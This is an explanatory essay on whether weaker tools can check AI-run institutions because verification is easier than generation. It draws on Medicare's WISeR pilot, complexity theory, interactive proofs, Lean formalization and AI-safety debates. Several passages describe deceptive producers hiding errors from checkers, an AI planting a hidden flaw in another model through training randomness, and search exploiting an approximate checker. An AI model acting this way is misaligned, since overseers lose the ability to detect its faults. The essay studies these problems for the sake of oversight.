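# Whether verification being easier than generation lets weaker tools check AI-run institutions

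## What is the argument that citizens and regulators need only be able to check?

The checking argument is that people can hold AI-run institutions to account with tools much weaker than the institutions' own, because checking work takes less ability than producing it. The idea comes from mathematics and computer science, where a simple program can confirm a proof that only a very capable person or AI system could find. AI safety researchers have also taken it up, including Jan Leike, who argues that evaluation is easier than generation. If the argument holds, a citizens' group, a newspaper or a small regulator does not need tools as capable as the systems it watches.

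### A patients' group and a denied claim

Since January 1, 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. It applies to patients in six US states who have traditional Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, hired private technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI. The companies receive a percentage of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim, as the journalist Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026). Two rules counter the incentive to deny requests. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

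Suppose a patients' group in Ohio wants to know whether these denials are right, and has only a small free model running on a laptop. It can start with one denial letter, the coverage rule the letter cites and the medical file the doctor sent. If the stated reason is that the patient never tried physical therapy, the group checks whether the rule requires therapy and whether the file contains therapy notes. A weak model can help with that kind of reading. The group does not have to build a system that reviews a whole state's requests within days, find out how the company's model works inside, or know enough about spines to decide the case from scratch.

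But checking saves work only if the decision letter gives a reason. If the letter is blank, the group has no stated reason to compare with the file and must redo the whole review itself. In March 2026 CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, about blank or incomplete decision letters. In the same message, CMS mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following program guidance. Such patterns are spread across thousands of cases, so nobody can find them by checking a single case.

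### What counts as an AI-run institution

An AI-run institution is an agency, firm, court or other body in which AI systems do most of the deciding or most of the work behind the decisions. Few whole institutions fit that description in 2026, but some single functions come close. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that software at the Kansas Department of Labor now decides routine claims, while staff take the cases that call for judgment. The WISeR pilot may be another example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. An outsider would want to check how much of that authority the companies' software exercises and how much their clinicians do.

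Other agencies keep people more involved in decisions. Michigan's health department uses an AI tool to read food-aid cases line by line before it pays benefits. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes an official who expects the tool to scan every case, whereas staff could review only a small number by hand. The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions. Services Australia, which pays that country's welfare benefits, automates parts of its work but says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it does not use AI to process claims. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. Its government aims to move half of its sectors, services and processes to AI agents within two years, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

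Courts and legislatures are at an earlier stage. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, mention a US federal judge who consults AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes, and a 2023 Brazilian law that AI wrote entirely. They do not expect AI to govern fully anytime soon, but think people "are already being governed with AI".

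### Why people might lose their hold on such institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of why people might lose influence through this shift. People steer governments and economies explicitly, by voting, buying and striking. They also steer them without trying to, because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that needs an educated workforce has a reason to fund schools, and a state that needs soldiers has to consider that they may refuse orders. Once AI supplies the labor and the profits that the state taxes, those reasons weaken, much as they have in states funded mainly by oil rather than by citizens' taxes. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, because agencies and firms that keep humans in their old roles fall behind competitors that do not, which creates constant pressure to replace them.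 Kulveit and colleagues expect the explicit controls to weaken too, because AI decision-making may become too complex for people to review, and any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

The checking argument is a reply to that last point. If a weak tool is enough, reviewers who rely on AI can use a system that is less powerful and easier for the public to control than the one under review. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar remedies, such as requiring AI outputs that humans can understand and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Their point about dependence is harder to answer this way, because a state that no longer needs its citizens could let them check everything and then ignore what they find.

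### The terms of the argument

The *producer* is the party that makes a claim, decision, proof or piece of work, and the *checker* is the person or tool that decides whether to accept it. In the Medicare example, the contractor is the producer and the patients' group is the checker. The *capability gap* is how much more able the producer is than the checker. The *checking advantage* is how much easier it is to check a piece of work than to produce it. A weak checker can check a strong producer's work when the checking advantage is large enough to make up for the capability gap. When the advantage is too small, the work may be easier to check than to produce but still too hard for this checker. People who say that checking is easier than producing sometimes go on to say that checking is easy, which is a much stronger claim.

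A producer can make checking easier by supplying a *certificate*, extra material that lets the checker confirm a claim by a fixed procedure. For example, checking from scratch the claim that 8,051 is not prime means trying one divisor after another. If the producer adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the checker only has to do one multiplication. No producer can write a prime as the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, so the procedure never accepts a false claim. Every number above 1 that is not prime can be written this way, so an honest producer who finds the factors can always get a true claim accepted.

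*Soundness* guarantees that the checker accepts a false claim with at most a small, stated probability. *Completeness* guarantees that it accepts a true, honestly supported claim with at least a stated probability. Either is trivial to get without the other, since a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete.

Outside arithmetic, the probabilities matter. Suppose a contractor claims that fewer than 5% of its denials are wrong. The patients' group checks 60 denials drawn at random and accepts the claim only if it finds no errors. If the true error rate is 5% or higher, the chance that all 60 are correct is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This soundness is respectable, and it holds whether the contractor has issued a thousand denials or a million. Completeness is poor, because a contractor with a true error rate of 1% would pass only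 about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰), even though its claim is true. A larger sample, with an allowance for a few errors, would treat honest contractors better. The calculation also assumes that the group can draw from the full list of denials and judge each case correctly, and much of the dispute is over whether checkers have that access and ability.

### The six premises

Written out, the argument is as follows.

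1. Checking a piece of work takes less ability than producing it.
2. This is true of the claims that matter about institutions, such as whether a denial was lawful, as well as of puzzles and proofs.
3. It remains true when the producer may be trying to deceive the checker.
4. The checker can see what it needs to see.
5. There are enough checkers for the volume of work.
6. A failed check has consequences for the institution.

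Therefore, citizens and regulators can hold AI-run institutions to account with tools much weaker than the institutions' own.

The premises can hold for one kind of claim and fail for another, so the conclusion has to be assessed for each kind. A better model would also help satisfy some premises more than others. If the checker lacks the records, or nobody is obliged to act on its findings, a very capable one is little more useful than a weak one.

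### What evidence bears on each premise

On premise 1, mathematicians have proved how much work a checker needs for certain kinds of claims. For everyday work, the evidence has to come from experiments, in which researchers compare how well a model solves problems with how well it grades solutions, or ask a weak model to judge a stronger one's answers. *LLM verification* (2025) roughly sorts tasks by how hard they are to verify. It is easy to verify that a sudoku solution is valid, that a formalized proof is sound or that code passes a specific test. It is hard to verify that a human-written proof is sound or that code fulfills its specification, the exact statement of what the code is supposed to do. Proofs and code appear in both groups, depending on whether someone has already put the standard into a form that a machine can apply.

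Premise 2 depends on how many of an institution's claims have such a standard, and on whether it is the right one. Michigan adopted its AI case reader partly because a new federal law makes states pay a share of food-aid costs according to their payment error rate. An outsider with a sample of case files might be able to confirm that rate. But the law does not count wrongful rejections as errors, as Michigan Advance noted, so confirming the rate would not show whether the state had turned away eligible families. Legislatures and regulators also struggle to translate legal requirements into technical ones, which Hadfield and Clark (2026) call a technical deficit in *Regulatory Markets*. The relevant evidence is a classification of the claims institutions actually make, together with experiments on work that has no answer key.

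Premise 3 concerns deception, which means a checker can no longer treat errors as accidents. WISeR's contractors have a financial reason to err toward denial, whether or not they do. A producer with such a motive, human or machine, can put its errors where the checker is least likely to look. Theorems that hold for every possible producer, even a deceptive one, are relevant to this premise, as are experiments in which a capable model argues for a wrong answer before a weaker judge.

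The evidence on premise 4 concerns which records institutions keep, who can get them and whether they are genuine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for documents on WISeR in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September (Cohen 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). Cohen, who works for the group, reads the records as showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. A later batch included CMS's letters to the contractors, but Hanson cautions that these do not establish that patients lost medically necessary care. Researchers with no access to the contractors have still learned something from general data on medical procedures. In the pilot's first six months, use of spinal steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted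 services by about 20%, according to a summary by Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. These figures measure how much care the program may have prevented, but they can't be used to identify which patients needed it.

The law sometimes gives the checker no access. Some US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program that forecasts reoffending. According to the Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due-process challenge to COMPAS while acknowledging its opacity. Technical remedies such as zero-knowledge proofs address part of this problem. They can convince a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, an essay that urges people to demand specific proofs from powerful machines, considers the problem of proving such statements solved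 only when there is little data, an algorithm can interpret it, and it is already known to be authentic.

Whether premise 5 holds depends on the number of cases and the hours and staff available to check them. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts. Citizens' own AI tools add to the workload. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite German social courts that largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. They also report that Australia's government, facing a wave of AI-generated freedom-of-information requests, has considered bringing back fees for such requests, which outside checkers depend on.

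Evidence on premise 6 comes mostly from what happened in past cases after an overseer found something wrong. In 2013 Michigan automated its review of unemployment cases with a system called MiDAS, and within two years the state had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 cases that the system had marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93% of them. Lawsuits and settlements followed, but by then the agency had demanded repayments of roughly five times the original benefits. With WISeR the consequences have so far been mixed. CMS threatened to withhold payment from its Ohio contractor over a late online portal. GAO found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect, because the notice behind it substantially affects the rights of providers and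 patients. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the program. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled, and the stopgap spending law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running.

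## Which claims can a weak checker settle however capable the other side is?

A weak checker can settle a claim, however capable the producer is, when the claim has an exact meaning and the checker can run a test that exposes a false version with a known probability. Computer scientists have worked out in detail which claims have such tests. There are many, including some that no person could settle unaided. But they are all statements about numbers, programs and fixed records, so how useful the tests are for checking institutions depends on how much of the institutions' work takes that form.

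### One example against every case

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the basic idea with a puzzle in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But if someone proposes a group, a laptop with the friendship records can check all 44,850 pairs of people in it in moments.

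NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, like this list of names, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. If two of the 300 are not friends, looking up that pair reveals it, however capable the person or AI system that supplied the names.

If the employee instead reports that no such group exists, there is no list to hand over. The claim covers every possible group, and nobody knows a general way to prove it with a short certificate. Most complexity theorists think there is none. Some claims of absence do have short certificates. If a court says it cannot find rooms for all of Monday's nine o'clock hearings, it can point to five hearings that have only four suitable rooms among them. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that such a bottleneck exists whenever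 the assignment is impossible. But his theorem applies to simple assignment problems, and the friendship puzzle has no known equivalent.

The same difference affects what outsiders can establish about an AI-run institution. A patients' group needs only one case to show that a Medicare contractor wrongly denied a request, but showing that the contractor wrongly denied nobody requires checking every case. Random sampling supports only a weaker claim about the rate of errors. If the contractor made one wrongful denial in 100,000 cases, a random sample of 60 would include it 0.06% of the time. A weak checker is therefore well placed to confirm a fault once somebody has found it, though finding it may take much more ability.

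### How sure anyone is that finding is harder

P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Whether P equals NP, meaning that every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find, was still an open problem on December 3, 2026, so the general belief that finding is harder than checking remains unproved. Fortnow believes that the two classes differ but does not expect a proof in his lifetime. A proof would require showing that every efficient method fails, including every possible neural network.

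Much of the checking argument would still hold if someone proved that P equals NP. The 44,850 lookups would still expose a false list. Checkers would also gain, because a quick method for finding any group that exists would also show when there is none. Fortnow points out that either answer might change little in practice. The method could be too slow to use, or the classes could differ while existing software copes well with the cases people care about. Generating answers is becoming easier in any case. In 2022 Fortnow thought it a distant dream that AI would fill in the details of a published proof, but wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI models now find the proofs themselves.

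The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a more specific guess about how hard finding a solution is. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set n true-or-false switches to satisfy every condition on a list, with each condition involving three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero, so that each extra switch multiplies the work by a constant factor. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a method, found by AI, that beats every such bound. Its exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), a shrinking fraction of n, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic, a rival company, published its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

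These results remove one reason for believing that finding is exponentially harder than checking. Many other hardness results assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support, though they may still be true. But even the new method takes far longer than checking a proposed setting, and it has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The method also gives no faster algorithm for many other NP problems. For the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

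### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication is a common task for which we can calculate how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. Multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or 10¹² when n is 10,000. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer with much less work.

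The producer claims that the product of the two matrices, A and B, is C. The checker tosses a coin for each of the 10,000 columns and records the results as a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, the two final lists are identical. Each of the three steps takes at most 10,000² = 10⁸ multiplications, so the whole check takes at most 3 × 10⁸.

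Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j. If every other coin toss stays fixed, switching the toss for column j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two final lists, in the row with the error, by exactly the size of the error. The lists can therefore agree for at most one of the two values. Both values are equally likely, so a single check catches a wrong product at least half the time. The chance that twenty independent checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty checks take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, which is 0.6% of the number the schoolbook method needs.

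Recomputing random entries would be far less effective. If the producer had altered one of the 10⁸ entries of C, each try would have a 1 in 100 million chance of catching it. Freivalds' test combines all the entries, so at least half of the possible checks would reveal even a single error. The producer must hand over C before the coin tosses, because a producer who knew them in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes.

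Faster ways of multiplying matrices would shrink the checking advantage. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81 operations, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In that case the advantage would have almost vanished for large matrices. According to a paper OpenAI released in November 2026, the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so the best possible method takes about n^2.25 operations. The paper includes a computer-checkable version of this main result. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the paper also gives a minimum number of operations for each matrix size, n^2.25 divided by 2, which the computer-checkable version does not cover.

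| Task, for n = 10,000 | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook multiplication | 10¹² |
| Minimum for any method of multiplying, according to OpenAI's paper | 5 × 10⁸ |
| One random check | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Twenty random checks | 6 × 10⁹ |

OpenAI's result supports the belief that finding is harder than checking, because it implies a gap between multiplying matrices and checking the product that grows with the size of the matrices. But the gap is small at this size, where n^2.25 is only 10 times n², and twenty checks take more computation than the paper's minimum for the multiplication. The checker's large advantage in practice depends on producers using methods that are much slower than that minimum.

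### Questioning a producer of unlimited power

Freivalds' checker receives one message and asks no questions. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied what a checker can gain by asking questions. They defined an interactive proof as a conversation between a checker, which has limited time and can use random numbers, and a producer with unlimited computing power. The conversation must have completeness and soundness, and soundness must hold whatever the producer does.

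Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon gave a simple example in which the producer claims that something does not exist. The example uses two large diagrams of numbered dots joined by lines, and the producer claims that no renumbering of the dots turns one diagram into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one diagram, renumbers its dots at random, and asks the producer which diagram it started from. If the claim is true, a sufficiently able producer can always tell. If it is false, the scrambled diagram is equally likely to have come from either original, so it holds no information about the toss. Even a producer of unlimited intelligence can then only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row.

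Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every question a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size has an interactive proof, however long the computation takes. Theorists call this class of questions PSPACE and write the result as IP = PSPACE. It covers the claim that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, and every yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently, because those questions are all in PSPACE, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes.

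In the technique behind the theorem, the producer commits to one claim after another. For example, the producer might start by claiming that none of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings of a 3-SAT puzzle with 100 switches satisfies all 300 of its conditions.

1. The checker turns the conditions into an arithmetic formula that equals 1 for a setting that works and 0 for any other. The claim is now that the formula adds up to 0 over all settings. The checker does all arithmetic modulo a prime number larger than 2¹⁰⁰, so that a nonzero total cannot pass for zero.
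2. The producer sends a polynomial, of degree at most 300, that shows how the total depends on the first switch.
3. The checker confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then replaces the first switch with a random number and asks the producer to justify the polynomial's value there, which is a claim about the remaining 99 switches.
4. The two repeat this for each switch. At the end the checker has a random number in place of every switch, and it evaluates the formula itself.

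A producer who starts with a false total must send a false polynomial, or the sum in step 3 will not match. Two different polynomials of degree 300 agree at no more than 300 points, so at a random number from such a large range, the false polynomial almost certainly differs from the true one. The producer must then defend another false claim with one fewer switch, and this repeats until the checker's own calculation exposes the error. The chance that a false claim survives all 100 rounds is below one in 10²⁵.

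This reasoning doesn't depend on how the producer works or what its goals are, so the guarantee applies to a deceptive system as much as to a careless one. But to send correct polynomials, an honest producer may have to add up a number of cases that doubles with every switch, so an institution could be right about a claim of absence and still be unable to prove it this way. Other methods require less computation. Some rely on cryptography and are safe only against producers that can't break it. In others, two competing provers expose each other's errors.

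### When the checker is a person who makes slips

All these guarantees assume the checker carries out every step correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask what remains of them when the checker is a person who makes mistakes and has time for only a limited number of checks.

The main example is a conference schedule. An AI system proposes the schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before any discussion with the system, the organizer writes a complete list of J requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organizer then picks one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule contains a conflict, each correctly executed check finds one with probability at least 1/J, whatever the system replies. The organizer may also ask for explanations,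 but these do not count as evidence, because the probability that they would expose a false claim is unknown.

The organizer needs a rule for when to stop checking. Let q be an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, which is 1 − 1/J here. Let c be a lower limit on the probability that the person executes the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most p = 1 − c(1 − q). The organizer keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after each pass. If the organizer will tolerate at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the score must reach 1/0.05, or 20, before the organizer accepts. The organizer rejects the claim if it fails any check or if the checks run out before the score reaches the threshold.

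The first of the two error bounds is that this rule accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if the system adapts its answers to everything the organizer has asked so far. When the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never rises. In the same way, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavorable game has at most a one in twenty chance of reaching $20.

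The second bound concerns true claims, and human slips lower it quickly. The probability that the organizer accepts a true claim is at least the product, over all checks, of the chance that the system answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. With a perfect system and a person who is 98% reliable, the guarantee after fifty checks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The actual rate could be higher, since some slips would still let a true claim through, but nobody can guarantee more without further information. If slips were independent, taking a second look at each apparent failure would raise the guarantee for fifty checks to about 98%, because a true requirement would fail both looks only 0.04% of the time.

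Random checks are also poor at finding a single hidden error. With 200 requirements, one conflict and no human error, the organizer needs 598 random draws to reach the 5% standard. Reading the list once would take 200 comparisons and would certainly find the conflict. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because one wrong entry affects half the possible checks. An agency's case files are more like the schedule, because a wrongful denial in one file leaves no trace in the others.

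Splitting a review into small checks can still make it more reliable, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with a small matrix product that a person checks by hand. Under their assumptions about mental effort, multiplying the matrices directly leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, above the 5% target. Five of Freivalds' checks take the same total effort, lower that maximum to 3.3%, and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. But if direct multiplication took half the assumed effort, it would also meet the targets for both kinds of error. The choice depends on how reliable people are at each kind of check, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. In their simulations, a second AI model took the person's place, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

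### Proofs that nobody has to follow

If the producer writes its argument in a formal language, software can check it and avoid human slips altogether. Lean is a programming language for this purpose, and its core program, the kernel, confirms that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all the finite ones. The theorem gives a complete list of them, so proving it requires showing both that the listed groups exist and that there are no others. Robert Griess proved the existence of the largest exceptional group, the Monster, by constructing it in 1980. Much of the difficulty lay in showing that the list is complete. The original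 proof, by some 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by its staff produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Nobody has to read the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups to know that its steps are valid. Formalizing the proof also exposed problems that human readers had missed or left unresolved. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the formal proof takes a different route.

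The reader still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means. According to the Lean manual, a successful check is valuable only if it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the risk with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would be discovered, since a false statement can't be proved. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a contractor defined "wrongful denial" so narrowly that no case could qualify, it could validly prove that it had made no wrongful denials.

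Some formal statements take much more effort to judge than others. The day after OpenAI's announcement about 3-SAT, Szeider published a note confirming that the Lean statement expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound. He took no position on the proof. Maier found the formal statement about matrix multiplication short and readable, and noticed that it leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. The meaning of the statement about the classification of groups, by contrast, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Xena reported not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it.

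A label such as "checked in Lean" can also mislead readers about what the check covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader would have to open the file to see what the code states.

Running the check also takes computing resources. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The patients' group could not have run this check on its laptop, though it could rely on a university or newspaper that had. The kernel can also contain errors, and its developers had to fix a soundness bug in 2026.

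### Whether requirements on institutions can be stated exactly

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that people control advanced AI through proofs of this kind. They argue that testing cannot guarantee the behavior of a system more capable than its testers, but a proof can, because even a very capable system cannot make a proven theorem false. People would write down the safety requirements, and AI would do the hard work of finding programs that meet them and proving that they do. A simple trusted program would check the proofs, and specially built hardware would run only code that came with one. This would be the strongest form of the checking argument for institutions, since citizens would not need to understand or trust the system.

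AI has greatly weakened one doubt from 2023, that formal proofs took too much labor. Even obvious facts can be laborious to formalize. In the Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step about computing time that seemed too obvious to mention in an informal proof but is very complicated to state and prove in Lean. By the time the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of one of the results Fortnow had used to illustrate the difficulty.

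A more serious objection is that many of the harms institutions cause have no exact specification. For example, proving that a Medicare contractor's program never denies medically necessary care would require defining medical necessity in terms of the data the program receives. Doctors disagree about individual cases, and the answer can depend on facts nobody recorded. A narrower requirement may be provable and still miss the harm. Because Michigan's payment error rate leaves out wrongful rejections, a proof that the state's software keeps the rate below 5% could be valid even if the software turned away eligible families.

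In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) regard translating empirical claims into formal ones as an unsolved problem. They also tested what happens when an approximate checker replaces an exact one. In their experiment, a producer generated up to 2,048 short programs for each task, and a checker picked the one it rated best. The exact checker ran each program and counted how many of eight required outputs were correct. The approximate checker had learned to predict this score from surface features, such as which instructions appeared. With one candidate, the average score was 0.08 under either checker. With 2,048 candidates, the exact checker's choices scored 0.83. The approximate checker's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.10, even as its ratings kept rising.

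The experiment was deliberately small, and in a larger version the approximate checker's results leveled off instead of collapsing. Both versions suggest that a more capable producer helps the public when the standard is exact and can exploit its flaws when it is not. This does not require any intent to deceive, because searching through more candidates was enough to find programs that scored well with the checker but did not work.

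Supporters of provable safety can reply that partial specifications are still useful. Some institutional rules are already close to arithmetic, such as the formula for a benefit payment or the deadline for an appeal. Others are procedural. For example, a regulator could require proof that a contractor's software never issues a denial without a clinician's recorded approval and never sends a letter without a stated reason. The rule about stated reasons would have prevented the blank letters in Washington State, but proof of a recorded approval would not show whether the clinician had read the file.

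AI could also help people write better specifications, for example by drafting a definition of wrongful denial and listing the past cases that the definition would classify differently than the original reviewers did. Someone would then have to decide whether the definition or the reviewers were right in each case, which a proof checker cannot do.

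## Is checking easier than producing outside mathematics?

Outside mathematics, checking is usually easier than producing when the checker knows what to look for and missing some faults is acceptable. Checking can be harder when the claim is that no fault exists or that nothing better is possible. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, because many of them hope to hand safety research to AI systems and check the results. Much of the disagreement, notably between Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and John Wentworth, an independent researcher, arises because the researchers have different kinds of claims in mind.

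### Leike's evidence from everyday life

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking is often easier than producing. He pointed to sports fans who can see who is winning though they could never play professionally, and to shoppers who can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. He added that companies spend far less time reviewing employees than the employees spend working, and that if managers learned nothing from the reviews, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

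His most precise example is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. For the papers rated highest, he puts agreement at 94%.

These figures are less impressive when compared with chance. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, gave 882 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted about 23%, so two committees deciding at random would have agreed about 65% of the time, mostly on rejections. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Committees picking so few papers at random would agree on about 94% of decisions, because they would both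 leave out almost every paper. The reviewers did learn something in their 12 hours, since the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, whereas a random committee would have rejected 77% of them. But their agreement doesn't show that the decisions were accurate, because both committees could have overlooked the same error.

Evidence on shopping and jobs is similarly mixed. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016) describes a comparison of Amazon ratings with objective tests of 1,272 products, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms. The higher-rated of two products performed better only 57% of the time, when a coin toss would get 50%. Leike expects this kind of trouble where buyers cannot test a product themselves, as with nutritional supplements, whose contents only a laboratory can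 measure. Managers judge workers better than shoppers judge products. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings of the same worker, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so promotions based on such ratings are far from random. The correlation was lower for managers (0.57) than for other staff (0.68), which suggests that a manager's work is harder to judge.

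Leike himself listed cases where checking is harder than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but working out whether scrambled data contains one is very hard. He also warned that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who did not know about this trick would miss it. If reviewers cannot safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding what it hides.

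By January 2026 Leike had become more optimistic about AI safety overall, but not about this problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that people can still read and understand what AI models produce, and that many current methods will not work the same way once people can't. He also reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", such as judging which research ideas are worth pursuing.

### Tasks that are easy, even or hard to check

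In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gave examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard to check, and harder to check. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

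The effort of checking also depends on what the checker has available. Wei points out that an answer key makes a math contest trivial to grade, and that thorough tests make some programs trivial to check. Knowing the right method helps too. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives as a task without one. The effort also depends on which claim is being checked. A visitor to the website can see that photos load, but not whether the site is leaking private messages.

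Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training depends on fast and reliable feedback. If he is right, AI-run institutions will improve fastest on whatever people can measure, such as the speed of decisions or Michigan's payment error rate. The AI could then be worst at the work that outsiders find hardest to check.

### Wentworth's objections

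Wentworth thinks the usual examples of checking being easier than producing come from a biased sample. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence of how common such problems are. He argues that everyday experience has a similar bias because people prefer to buy and delegate work they can check.

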